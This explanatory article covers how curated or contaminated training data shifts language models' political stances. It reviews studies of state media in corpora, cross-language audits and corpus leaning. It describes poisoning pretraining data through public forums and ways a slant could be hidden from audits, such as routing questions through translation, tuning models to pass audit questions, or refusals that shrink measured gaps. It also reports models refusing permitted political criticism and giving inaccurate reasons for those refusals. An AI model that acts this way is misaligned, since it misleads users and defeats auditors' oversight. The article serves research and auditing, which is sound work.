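# Ideological capture of AI values through curated training data, and why it is hard to detect

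## What ideological capture through training data means

Ideological capture of a language model happens when someone uses control of its training data to shift its value judgements lastingly towards one outlook without telling its users. A language model is a program that writes by predicting what text comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, called the corpus, which contains opinions as well as facts. Whoever curates the corpus, by deciding what goes into it and in what proportion, therefore has some influence over how the finished model talks about taxes, immigration or abortion.

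Ideological capture matters in practice because people ask chatbots for political information and moral advice. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which talking with a politically slanted model shaped users' own opinions. The subject also involves an old dispute in political philosophy over whether anyone can be neutral.

### How text becomes disposition

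In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p over the corpus, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token.

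Suppose n documents contain the words "the rent cap was a", and k of them continue with "success" and the rest with "mistake". If a model gives "success" the probability q and "mistake" the probability 1 − q, its total loss on that word is −k log q − (n − k) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = k/n. The model that best predicts a corpus therefore reproduces the balance of opinion in it, regardless of which side is right.

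Real models do more than count phrases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that predicting text well requires a working picture of the people who write it and appear in it. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, for example, a model has to represent what Obama believes, and to continue an argument on a web forum, it has to represent both people involved. The base model that results from pretraining can therefore write from many different points of view.

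Later stages turn the model into an assistant, usually with smaller and more specialised datasets at each stage. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes this general pattern, and *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives figures for a current model whose data and code are public. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. A middle stage used the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. In post-training, copies of the model practised in five domains, such as search and tool use, while an automatic checker scored the results. The team merged the copies and finally trained the merged model on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations.

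*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains that post-training for ordinary chatbots commonly has two parts. Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-word training on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Preference training then uses judgements about which answers are better. Developers either train a second model to score answers and adjust the first one to score highly, or train the first model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

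According to Marks and colleagues, post-training selects one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can play, and refines it. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains why a model that predicts slanted text well may also give slanted answers. The model answers by predicting what the Assistant would say next, and it bases the Assistant on the people and opinions in its training data.

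There is evidence that base models already have moral and political leanings. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used four base models and no human labels to search for the set of true-or-false moral verdicts that were most predictable from one another under each model. These verdicts matched crowdsourced judgements at least 81% of the time. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that most base models had political leanings in line with their data, though this correlation does not prove that the data caused them.

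In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model on each of two popular datasets, asked it about immigration at intervals during training, and used GPT-4o to classify its answers. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older chatbot that tended to answer neutrally, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. On Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises in following instructions, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed, while the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration. Standard preference training afterwards changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed similar values.

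### Capture, contamination and drift

Value contamination is the entry of slanted material into a corpus without the developer's intent or knowledge. It happens often, for example when a web crawler collects state media articles along with everything else. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, show that outsiders can introduce such material through public discussion pages, because anyone can post there, crawlers collect the posts, and some of the text survives the developer's filters. Contamination may also occur without anyone planting it. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, attribute the problem to the fact that most models learn from internet data, whose default outlook is then encoded in billions of parameters that nobody can trace back to a source.

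Contamination can become capture, as when a propagandist posts on enough forums to change a model's judgements. The propagandist then has some control over the model's training data, even though the developer never agreed to it.

Ideological drift is a change in a model's stances between two versions or two stages of training. A stance is a consistent tendency to support or oppose a position across many wordings of the question, so a single odd answer does not count. The immigration results of Bhatia and colleagues are an example of drift. The term refers only to the measured change, and capture is one possible cause of it.

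Ideological capture is not the only thing that can make a chatbot sound partisan. A system prompt, the standing instruction an operator places before every conversation, can tell the model to favour a party, but it doesn't change the weights, and its effect ends when the operator deletes it. Live web search can bring slanted pages into a single answer, but that influence ends when search is turned off. Openly declared values are more like capture, because they also work through training. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models, which Marks and colleagues, writing on the company's research blog, describe as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character for an AI to be. Users can read that document and object to it. This disclosure separates the approach from capture, but only as far as the disclosure is complete.

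### The four operations of curation

A curator can do four things to a corpus. The rent cap serves again as an invented example:

- Select: a developer licenses the archive of a landlords' magazine and does not approach the tenants' newsletter.
- Remove: a filter deletes every forum post that contains a swear word, and angry tenants swear more than landlords do.
- Repeat: the developer shows the model one economist's critical essay fifty times and every other document once.
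- Write: the developer has a language model produce ten thousand short stories in which a rent cap ruins a town.

The last of these, which produces what are called synthetic documents, used to be expensive but no longer is. The pipelines behind *K2-Horizon* produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, much of it mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The same pipelines could produce political essays.

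Removal is the hardest of the four to object to, because it adds nothing to the data. Suppose a corpus has ten documents on the rent cap, all accurate. Six describe good results, such as a tenant who kept her flat, and call the cap a success. Four describe bad results, such as a builder who cancelled a project, and call it a mistake. The developer then drops every text under 300 words as low quality, which removes four of the six favourable documents because they are short posts by tenants.

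| Corpus | "Success" | "Mistake" | Probability of "success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten documents | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| After the length filter | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |

The majority view has reversed. If the model always gives its most likely word, its answer changes from "success" to "mistake". A fact-checker would find no errors in the six remaining documents.

A model's opinions can be more lopsided than its training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built eleven fine-tuning corpora from American survey questions. The share of answers typical of one group (Democrats rather than Republicans, for instance) ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On questions the corpus covered, all three base models exaggerated the imbalance when they answered directly. When they reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the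 proportion in the data. Answers to questions outside the corpus shifted in the same direction, but less. Adding general task data to dilute the opinions did not remove the effect. The post-training sets were small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to pretraining.

### Facts, stances and moral reasoning

How many flats builders finished after the cap came in is a factual question, and someone can check a model's answer against records. Whether the town should keep the cap is a policy question, and an answer expresses a stance. Bhatia and colleagues draw the same distinction between asking for the current immigration rate and asking whether a country should stop immigration.

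A model's stance rests on its moral reasoning, meaning which considerations it counts and how heavily it weighs them. Two models may both oppose the cap, one because it breaks contracts and the other because it leads to fewer homes. They agree until breaking a contract would produce more homes. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, separate moral reasoning into testable parts: spotting the morally relevant features, weighting them (they had models distribute 100 points), giving reasons, reaching a judgement, and noticing what information is missing. They object to tests that score only the verdict, since a system could predict people's verdicts well and still reason badly.

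Training can move this layer too. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports on copies of one model trained on different ethical outlooks. The starting model agreed with 63% of statements typical of deontology, the view that duties and rules determine what is right. A copy with broad training in consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, agreed with 13%. Training on two narrower consequentialist samples lowered the figure only to 32% and 56%. In *MoralReason* (2025), reinforcement learning shifted a small model towards utilitarian or deontological reasoning on request, but virtue ethics was harder to teach.

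Commercial models also differ here. According to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 59% of its own judgements utilitarian, while GPT-5.5 labelled 41–45% of its judgements deontological. A model's label for its own reasoning is weak evidence of what produced the verdict. The model may be imitating the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitment underneath, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), following Haas and colleagues, calls the "facsimile problem". According to *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026), most existing tests compare a model's broad values with those of human respondents and pay little attention to the principles that turn values into judgements. A curator who changed only how much weight a model gives to competing considerations could leave most of its survey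 answers unchanged.

### The dispute over neutrality

The length filter in the toy example may have had no political purpose. The full set of ten documents was not neutral, though, because it held whatever people had happened to write. Fisher and colleagues argue that no corpus or model can be neutral, because the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, silence helps whichever side is already stronger, and even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Ceron and colleagues add that giving every opinion equal room could mean including defenses of Nazism.

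If every corpus is slanted, calling one "captured" may only mean that the speaker dislikes its slant. The tenants and the landlords would disagree about whether the filtered corpus was captured or clean. Kelly's philosophical study *Bias* (2022) gives this suspicion some support, arguing that our views on a topic constrain, both rationally and psychologically, which sources we regard as biased about it.

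The usual reply is to stop looking for a neutral baseline and ask instead whether somebody meant to move the model's judgements, whether they hid it, and whether the result departs from a standard they had stated. Kelly's theory fits this approach, since it treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the book with the example of a biased coin, which departs from the standard that fair coins set. If a developer announces that it removes only spam and duplicates, and its logs show that it removed tenants' posts, we can tell that it has broken its own rule without knowing the correct ratio of tenants to landlords.

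American procurement policy has a roughly similar rule, based on intent and disclosure. A July 2025 White House order on language models bought by federal agencies forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

The same order shows how the reply can fail. It gives one example of an ideological dogma, "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), a cause of the American left. The Office of Management and Budget's later guidance to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the rule without those words. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) calls the order an attempt to force companies into line with the administration's agenda. A stated standard can itself be partisan, and a model that meets it perfectly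 will pass any test for departures from it. Kelly's theory avoids this by requiring the norm to be genuine, but the parties can then dispute which norms are genuine, which raises the same objection again.

Intent is also hard to establish. Fisher and colleagues concede that nobody can fully discern the intent behind a decision, and a length filter produces the same file whether its author disliked tenants or short posts. Concealment does little to distinguish capture from ordinary curation as long as most companies keep their training data secret for commercial reasons. The reply is therefore strong against a developer that has published a specific standard and kept records, but weak against one that has published nothing. This is a reason to support Ceron and colleagues' call for a corpus whose composition is documented and legible, whatever its balance.

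### Why answers alone do not settle the history

Without such records, an auditor has only the model's answers, and different training histories can give the same answers to any finite set of questions. In the toy corpus, the filter left two documents in favour of the rent cap and four against. A developer who removed nothing and wrote eight new documents against it would have six and twelve, and the ideal predictor would again give "success" a probability of one third. The same would be true of a model trained on documents from a town where opinion really did divide that way. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a related result for models that can detect signs of being tested: good behaviour in a finite evaluation shows only that a model belongs to a class of candidates that behave alike in that evaluation and may differ elsewhere. Such tests still catch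 failures and set bounds on behaviour within the range they cover. This limit applies to any output audit, which relies only on replies to prompts. A white-box audit, which also reads or alters a model's internals, can sometimes reveal more. Liu and colleagues compared models that all ended up leaning Democratic on the survey questions, and partly undid the last stage of their training by shrinking its changes to the weights. About 1% of the matching answers flipped to the Republican side in models whose first stage of training had also leaned Democratic, compared with 59% in models whose first stage had leaned Republican.

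## Chinese state media in the training data of commercial models

The Chinese government scripts some of the news its newspapers print. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses six studies to trace this material from the web into training data and then into commercial chatbots' answers. As far as anyone knows, this is value contamination rather than capture. The companies did not choose the slant, and the researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence language models in the past.

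OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot trace whether a given article was used to train ChatGPT or Claude. The six studies instead test separate steps in the path from state media to model output, and the strength of their evidence varies considerably.

### Finding the text in an open corpus

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection built from five web-crawl datasets. They compared its 189.5 million Chinese documents with 530,694 news articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the party's official study app. They call the two sets of articles together "state-coordinated media".

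A program compares a web document with a state article by listing every run of five consecutive words in each and computing the cosine similarity of the two lists. The similarity is 0 if the texts share no runs and 1 if they contain the same runs in the same proportions. If each text has 100 different runs and they share 20, the similarity is 20 / (√100 × √100) = 0.2. According to the project site's page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, 0.2 was the cut-off for a match.

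About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. That is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia and 16 times the share from Baidu, a Chinese search company whose sites include an encyclopedia. The share within a given subject matters more than the overall share, because a model learns to write about party meetings, for example, mostly from documents that mention them. Among documents naming Chinese leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% and was highest for the party's plenums.

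UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread through reposts and ordinary web pages. If that proportion holds throughout the corpus, a developer who blocked every known government and news site would still keep about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million documents. The copies also lose the label identifying their source. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the researchers' worry that a chatbot then "severs information and opinion from their source".

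The method detects shared wording, not shared opinion. It would count a dissident's blog post that quotes a long passage of a speech to attack it, but would miss an admiring paraphrase. The comparison with Wikipedia also counts each document once, although a developer can train a model on Wikipedia several times. CulturaX is a stand-in for commercial training data, which a company that had noticed the problem could have filtered differently.

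### The memorised-phrase test

The second study looked for signs that commercial models had been trained on the same material. A model trained on many copies of a passage can often complete it from memory, so an auditor can supply the first half and check whether the model produces the rest.

Waight and colleagues used 2,000 twenty-word phrases, half from state-coordinated media and half from general Chinese web text. A statistical method picked the phrases that best distinguished the two collections. The models always gave their most probable continuation. According to the project site's page *Memorization Evidence*, the score is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's ending into the real one, divided by the length. A score below 0.4 counted as memorised, so a model could get seven characters wrong in a twenty-character ending and still pass.

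The commercial models completed between 3% and 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as they completed the general web phrases. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the rate would have been nearly zero if the models had not memorized the phrases. That is probably too strong, because party language is full of stock formulas and a model that had learned the style could guess some endings, especially with a tolerance of seven characters in twenty. But a model would still need exposure to the style to learn it. The test is decent evidence that the models were trained on this kind of text, but it cannot identify which site the text came from or measure any effect on the models' opinions.

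### Training a model on scripted news

Testing whether training data affects a model's answers requires changing the data and observing the answers. The third study continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, Meta's open-weight model, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other news from state-controlled outlets, or general text from CulturaX. An LLM judge then compared each retrained model's answers with those of a baseline that had received only instruction fine-tuning, and picked the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the judge picked the retrained model's answer 50% of the time, that would mean no difference between the two.

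The model retrained on 6,400 scripted documents won almost 80% of the comparisons on Chinese-language questions about China. In an example from Good Authority, the model was asked whether China is an autocracy. Before the extra training, it said yes, with power concentrated in the central government. Afterwards it replied that "China is not an autocratic country" and that the socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy". The second answer adopts the party's definition of democracy without getting any date or event wrong.

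All three sets of documents made the model more favourable, according to the project site's page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news and then general Chinese text. The 80% therefore includes the effect that any Chinese web text would have had. A fairer measure of the scripted news is how much larger its effect was than that of general text, though this may be an underestimate because general Chinese text also contains some state media text.

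This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers controlled the training data, so it provides the strongest evidence of causation, but its evidence on the size of the effect is much weaker. A win rate measures how often one answer is more favourable, not by how much, so a slight but consistent shift could also produce 80%. Models also respond more to documents they have seen recently, as the researchers caution. The scripted articles came in one concentrated block at the end of Llama's training, whereas in a commercial model's training data they are scattered among trillions of other words. The experiment shows that this text can push a model in the expected direction, but not how far it pushed GPT-4o.

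The effect also appeared in languages other than the one in the documents. It was largest in those with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and weaker in English. If commercial models had learned from the same material, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, which anyone with access to a chatbot can test.

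### Asking the same question in two languages

In this comparison, the model's weights, the company and the question stay the same, and almost nothing changes except the language. A Chinese question makes the model draw more on what it learned from Chinese documents, so a difference between the two answers points to a difference between the training text in the two languages.

Questions about other countries control for the possibility that answers to Chinese prompts might be warmer about every government, or that translation might make them sound so. Waight and colleagues took 18 question templates, such as whether a certain person is a good leader, and filled them with names of leaders, countries and institutions from six nations, producing 828 prompts. In a blind comparison of answers from GPT-3.5, nine annotators judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable 75.3% of the time when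 the question was about China. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, the figure for the other questions was 52.8%, which was not distinguishable from chance. The gap of 22.5 percentage points is better evidence of favourability specific to China than the 75.3% alone.

The human test used a model that was already old in 2026. For the other models, the fourth study used LLM judges, with GPT-4o judging OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus judging Anthropic's. A judge may share the slant of the model it assesses, though that would more likely hide a difference than create one.

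Researchers who write their own questions can also unintentionally choose ones that produce the effect. The fifth study therefore took 822 political queries that real people had typed in Chinese from the WildChat dataset and had GPT-4o translate them into English. The Chinese version drew the more favourable answer nearly 75% of the time from Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68% of the time from GPT-4o. People who volunteer their chats to a research dataset are not typical users, but they had no reason to write questions that would suit the hypothesis.

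The sixth study extended the test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Most text in a language such as Turkmen or Vietnamese comes from one country, so a single government could control much of it, which is not the case for Spanish. The researchers asked roughly 135 questions per country in English and in the local language, then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly ranking of how freely journalists can work. Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was more favourable than its English one 75% of the time in the countries with the worst press freedom, and 54% of the time in those with the best.

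Waight and colleagues say that this result is correlational. Countries without a free press may also have less text online, and models may write less well in their languages. Thirty-seven countries are too few to separate such factors. The study is valuable mainly because it rules out explanations that apply only to China.

### Why the comparison misses some slants

A little algebra shows what the method can and cannot detect. Let F(L) be how favourable a model's answers about China are in language L, and split it into two parts:

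F(L) = u + s(L)

Suppose a model's favorability toward the Chinese government in language L is F(L) = u + s(L), where u is the slant it has in every language and s(L) is the slant added by text in language L. Comparing Chinese with English measures F(Chinese) − F(English) = s(Chinese) − s(English). Because u cancels out, a model could praise the Chinese government to any degree in both languages and still show no gap.

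DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, comes close to this. When the researchers reran the audit on newer models, its Chinese answer about China won only 59% of the time. Yet the project site's page *Model Audit* notes that its English answers were already strongly favourable, calling the political system a "whole-process people's democracy" and the legal system "fundamentally fair and just". An auditor who looked only at the gap would have ranked it among the less affected models. (Chinese law regulates the training data of domestic models, which gives DeepSeek's case a possible cause that GPT and Claude lack.)

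The remedy was to compare models with each other in the same language. *Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the site, treats nine models in two languages as eighteen players in a tournament. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength θ and sets the probability that player i beats player j at θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ). DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages, with odds of about 40 to 1 against an average model, which means it would win about 98% of the time.

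However, the tournament only ranks the models against each other, so if all nine had the same slant to the same degree, they would tie. One of the two judges was also a DeepSeek model, which is not ideal for testing whether DeepSeek is biased.

A developer could also close the language gap without removing its cause. The simplest way would be to translate every Chinese question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back, which would leave the weights and the corpus unchanged. Another way would be to fine-tune the model to give matching answers to likely audit questions. In either case, the state text could still affect tasks that no audit covers, such as choosing facts for a school essay on a protest. Liu and colleagues' experiment, which partly undid the last stage of training, suggests that an earlier leaning can survive under answers that look balanced.

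Refusals are a third way to hide a slant, perhaps an accidental one. In the rerun, the researchers dropped any prompt that a model refused in either language. If a model refuses the questions on which its answers would differ most, this shrinks its measured gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the 828 prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.8%. In *Cross-National Audit*, which covered 37 countries, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the prompts and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%. Counting refusals as answers instead of dropping them is no better, because a refusal usually loses to a real answer, so a model that refuses more often in one language would appear slanted for that reason alone.

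### Other explanations for the gap

The most serious rival explanation is that the gap comes mainly from criticism missing from the training data, rather than from the state articles in it. A government that controls the press adds its own articles and also prevents critical ones. Good Authority notes that where local media may not criticise the government, the training data will contain less criticism. The finding that even general Chinese text made Llama more favourable fits this explanation well. Filtering out propaganda cannot restore articles that journalists never published, so a developer who removed all 3.1 million matching documents might only narrow the gap.

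The model may also be adapting to its audience. Someone who asks in Chinese about the Communist Party is more likely to live in China, and a model trained to please its users might soften its answer to suit them. The user would get the same slanted answer, but post-training would be at least partly responsible. The control questions do not rule this out, because a model could adapt its answers to Chinese readers only when the subject is China.

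Post-training could differ by language in other ways. A company might employ different raters for Chinese conversations or test its models less thoroughly in Chinese, and nobody outside the companies can check. The Llama experiment, where extra pretraining text was enough to shift the answers, is evidence against post-training being the full explanation, as is the similar pattern across models from several companies. The researchers' claim that state media control is one influence on these models is well supported, but how much of the gap it explains is still unknown.

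### The same tests on newer models

The original audits date from 2023 and 2024, and the companies had largely retired the audited models by the time *Nature* published the results. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, built the project site to repeat the audits on models current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. For most comparisons, a panel of six LLM judges replaced the single judge, which reduces the concern about models grading their own output.

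Every model gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and the local-language advantage across 38 countries, including China, and finds that newer models tend to be even more positive towards China in Chinese. The differences in wording can be quite mild. In one of the researchers' examples, reported in ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. It said in English that people do not generally consider it one, but in Chinese that the answer depends on how one defines democracy.

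Messing also found that the newer models completed far more of the memorised phrases. A rise is plausible because larger models memorise more, but some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models received an instruction to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older models. The scoring searched the whole reply for the best match, so longer replies had more chances to match.

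### Refusals to criticise restrictive leaders

The language comparison cannot detect a bias that appears when everyone asks in English. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, kept the language fixed and varied the government. The Board's staff gave ten models from six companies seven requests about each of four leaders or institutions in each of ten places, and repeated each request five times. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address, and they produced 13,524 usable responses.

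Two of the requests asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The average conceals large differences between models. The report gives these rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
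| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but only one shows the pattern. If web text alone caused the refusals, two models from the same company would probably behave more alike. The Oversight Board suspects that training data supplies weak associations and later alignment work produces the more consistent behaviour, but it says it cannot determine the cause.

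The models' refusals also don't seem to simply follow local law. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the critical requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Turkey punishes insults to its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each produced all five flyers against President Erdoğan. A model would behave in roughly this way if it had learned to associate certain names with political danger, or if its developer had trained it to be careful about certain countries.

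The models' own explanations do not help decide between these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once refused to make a flyer about Erdoğan, saying it could not target any political figure "regardless of country", but it made the flyer every time when it was about Donald Trump or King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy to a user in Australia, where that law does not apply. The Oversight Board warns that such statements are unreliable explanations of why a model refused.

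Opinion questions gave a more mixed result. The models refused 41% of them for both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to advise supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The model's reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those no-protest answers, so much of this may be concern for the user's safety rather than sympathy for the government. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 60 opinion questions about China in English, and all 60 answers were favourable. This fits the later finding that its successor favours China in both languages.

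American regulators have concentrated on deliberate distortion. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the Oversight Board's findings with a policy that the Federal Trade Commission proposed the same month, aimed at companies that train models to distort answers "surreptitiously" for ideological reasons. A rule about a company's intentions would not cover a slant that its model picked up from the web by accident. The Oversight Board instead asks developers to publish the government requests they receive, tell users when a legal restriction has shaped a refusal, and look for restrictions that their models have learned unintentionally. The last request is the relevant one for state media in training data, because developers have to find an influence before they can disclose it.

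## Political leaning measured in open training corpora

A developer can look for a political slant in its own corpus by drawing a random sample of documents and counting the views in them. Outsiders can do this only when the corpus is public. Ceron and colleagues did it for OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three models with open data. Their study was first posted in September 2025, and the figures here come from the 2026 revision. Waight and colleagues could search CulturaX for articles they already had, but nobody has a master list of partisan documents, so Ceron's team had to judge each document by its content.

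The team chose the three models because their training data do not overlap. Models trained on the same documents would probably agree with one another, so we would learn little from their agreement.

### Sampling and labelling the documents

Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of OLMo 3, takes up about four terabytes, which is too much to classify in full. The team therefore used reservoir sampling, which reads through the documents once and gives each the same chance of selection. The program keeps the first N documents, then keeps each later document, number i, with probability N/i, replacing a random earlier pick. N was 500,000 for Dolma 3 and 200,000 for the other corpora, except for one post-training set that was small enough to process whole. The team excluded collections of code and mathematics, as well as text that was not in English.

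Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), the policies a document supports, and the sides of an issue it leaves out. If one model labelled a document left and the other labelled it neutral, the document counted as left. If one label was left and the other right, Gemma's label was used. The neutral label covered both centrist and non-political texts.

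| Dataset | Training stage | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, middle stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

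Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets, and the imbalance is by far the largest in the two post-training sets. Those sets contain less political content (about 2.5% of documents, compared with 5.4% in pretraining data), and very little of it leans right. In the fine-tuning sample, 523 of 144,927 documents are right-leaning.

The topics in the post-training data suggest one reason. Several clusters of its political documents have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect" alongside "assistant" and "request". These documents are probably exercises that teach the assistant to refuse demeaning requests. A classifier whose instructions list social justice as a left-wing cause may well count such an exercise as left-leaning, even if its author only meant to teach politeness.

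### How far to trust the labels

The team tested the two classifiers on 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled. The classifiers correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and labelled most of the rest neutral. If they make the same errors on web text, the true left-to-right ratios are higher than the reported ones. Correcting RefinedWeb's reported ratio of 2.27 for these error rates gives about 3.0.

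False alarms, meaning neutral documents wrongly marked as political, could bias the result the other way. Neutral articles made up 39% of the news test but make up more than 95% of RefinedWeb, so even a low false-alarm rate matters. If the classifiers wrongly marked 2% of RefinedWeb's neutral documents as left-leaning, those errors would account for 1.9 of the 3.13 percentage points, and right-leaning documents would outnumber left-leaning ones if the "right" labels were all correct. The rate may be far below 2%, since most web pages are not about politics. The team also checked the classifiers on hand-labelled documents from Dolma, with better results, but that check left out neutral documents and so cannot measure false alarms. The ratio's 95% confidence interval, 2.17 to 2.38, accounts only for sampling error.

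The classifiers are language models and may have political leanings of their own. A left-leaning classifier might treat left-leaning text as the norm and label it neutral, which would fit the errors on the news articles. This bias would hide a leftward skew in the measurements rather than create a false one.

As a further check, Ceron and colleagues matched web addresses to 94 popular American news outlets, which they classed as left-leaning (74) or right-leaning (20). Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the matched documents in Dolma 3. They describe this estimate as independent of the classifier, but they counted only documents that the classifier had already marked left or right. Left-leaning outlets also make up 79% of the list, so they would supply that share of the documents if every outlet contributed equally. The check supports the direction of the skew but adds little evidence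 about its size.

### Scoring stances in the data and in the models

To compare data with models, the team needed something more specific than left and right. They used eight policy issues: an expanded welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society (civil rights and gender equality, for instance), an open foreign policy, free-market economics, budget restraint, law and order, and restrictive migration policy. GPT-5.4 mini marked documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on each issue. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the stance of the data is

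stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour). In the RefinedWeb sample, 658 documents supported an expanded welfare state and 310 opposed it, so the stance is 348/968, or 0.36. On restrictive migration policy the counts were 234 and 280, which gives −0.09.

The formula excludes neutral documents, and the score does not depend on how many documents take a side. Three supporters and one opponent score 0.5, as do three thousand supporters and one thousand opponents. The score therefore describes the balance of opinion on an issue but not how much of the training data discusses it. Some issues are also harder to score than others. When two people labelled 200 documents by hand, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on budget restraint.

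To test the models, the team took 239 statements from voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties, in seven European countries. One statement is that childcare should be free for all parents on at least three days a week. Each statement came in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the meaning reversed. The team paired each version with 12 instructions, which gave 72 prompts per statement, and ran every prompt 30 times on each model. Each model therefore gave 2,160 answers per statement and over half a million in total.

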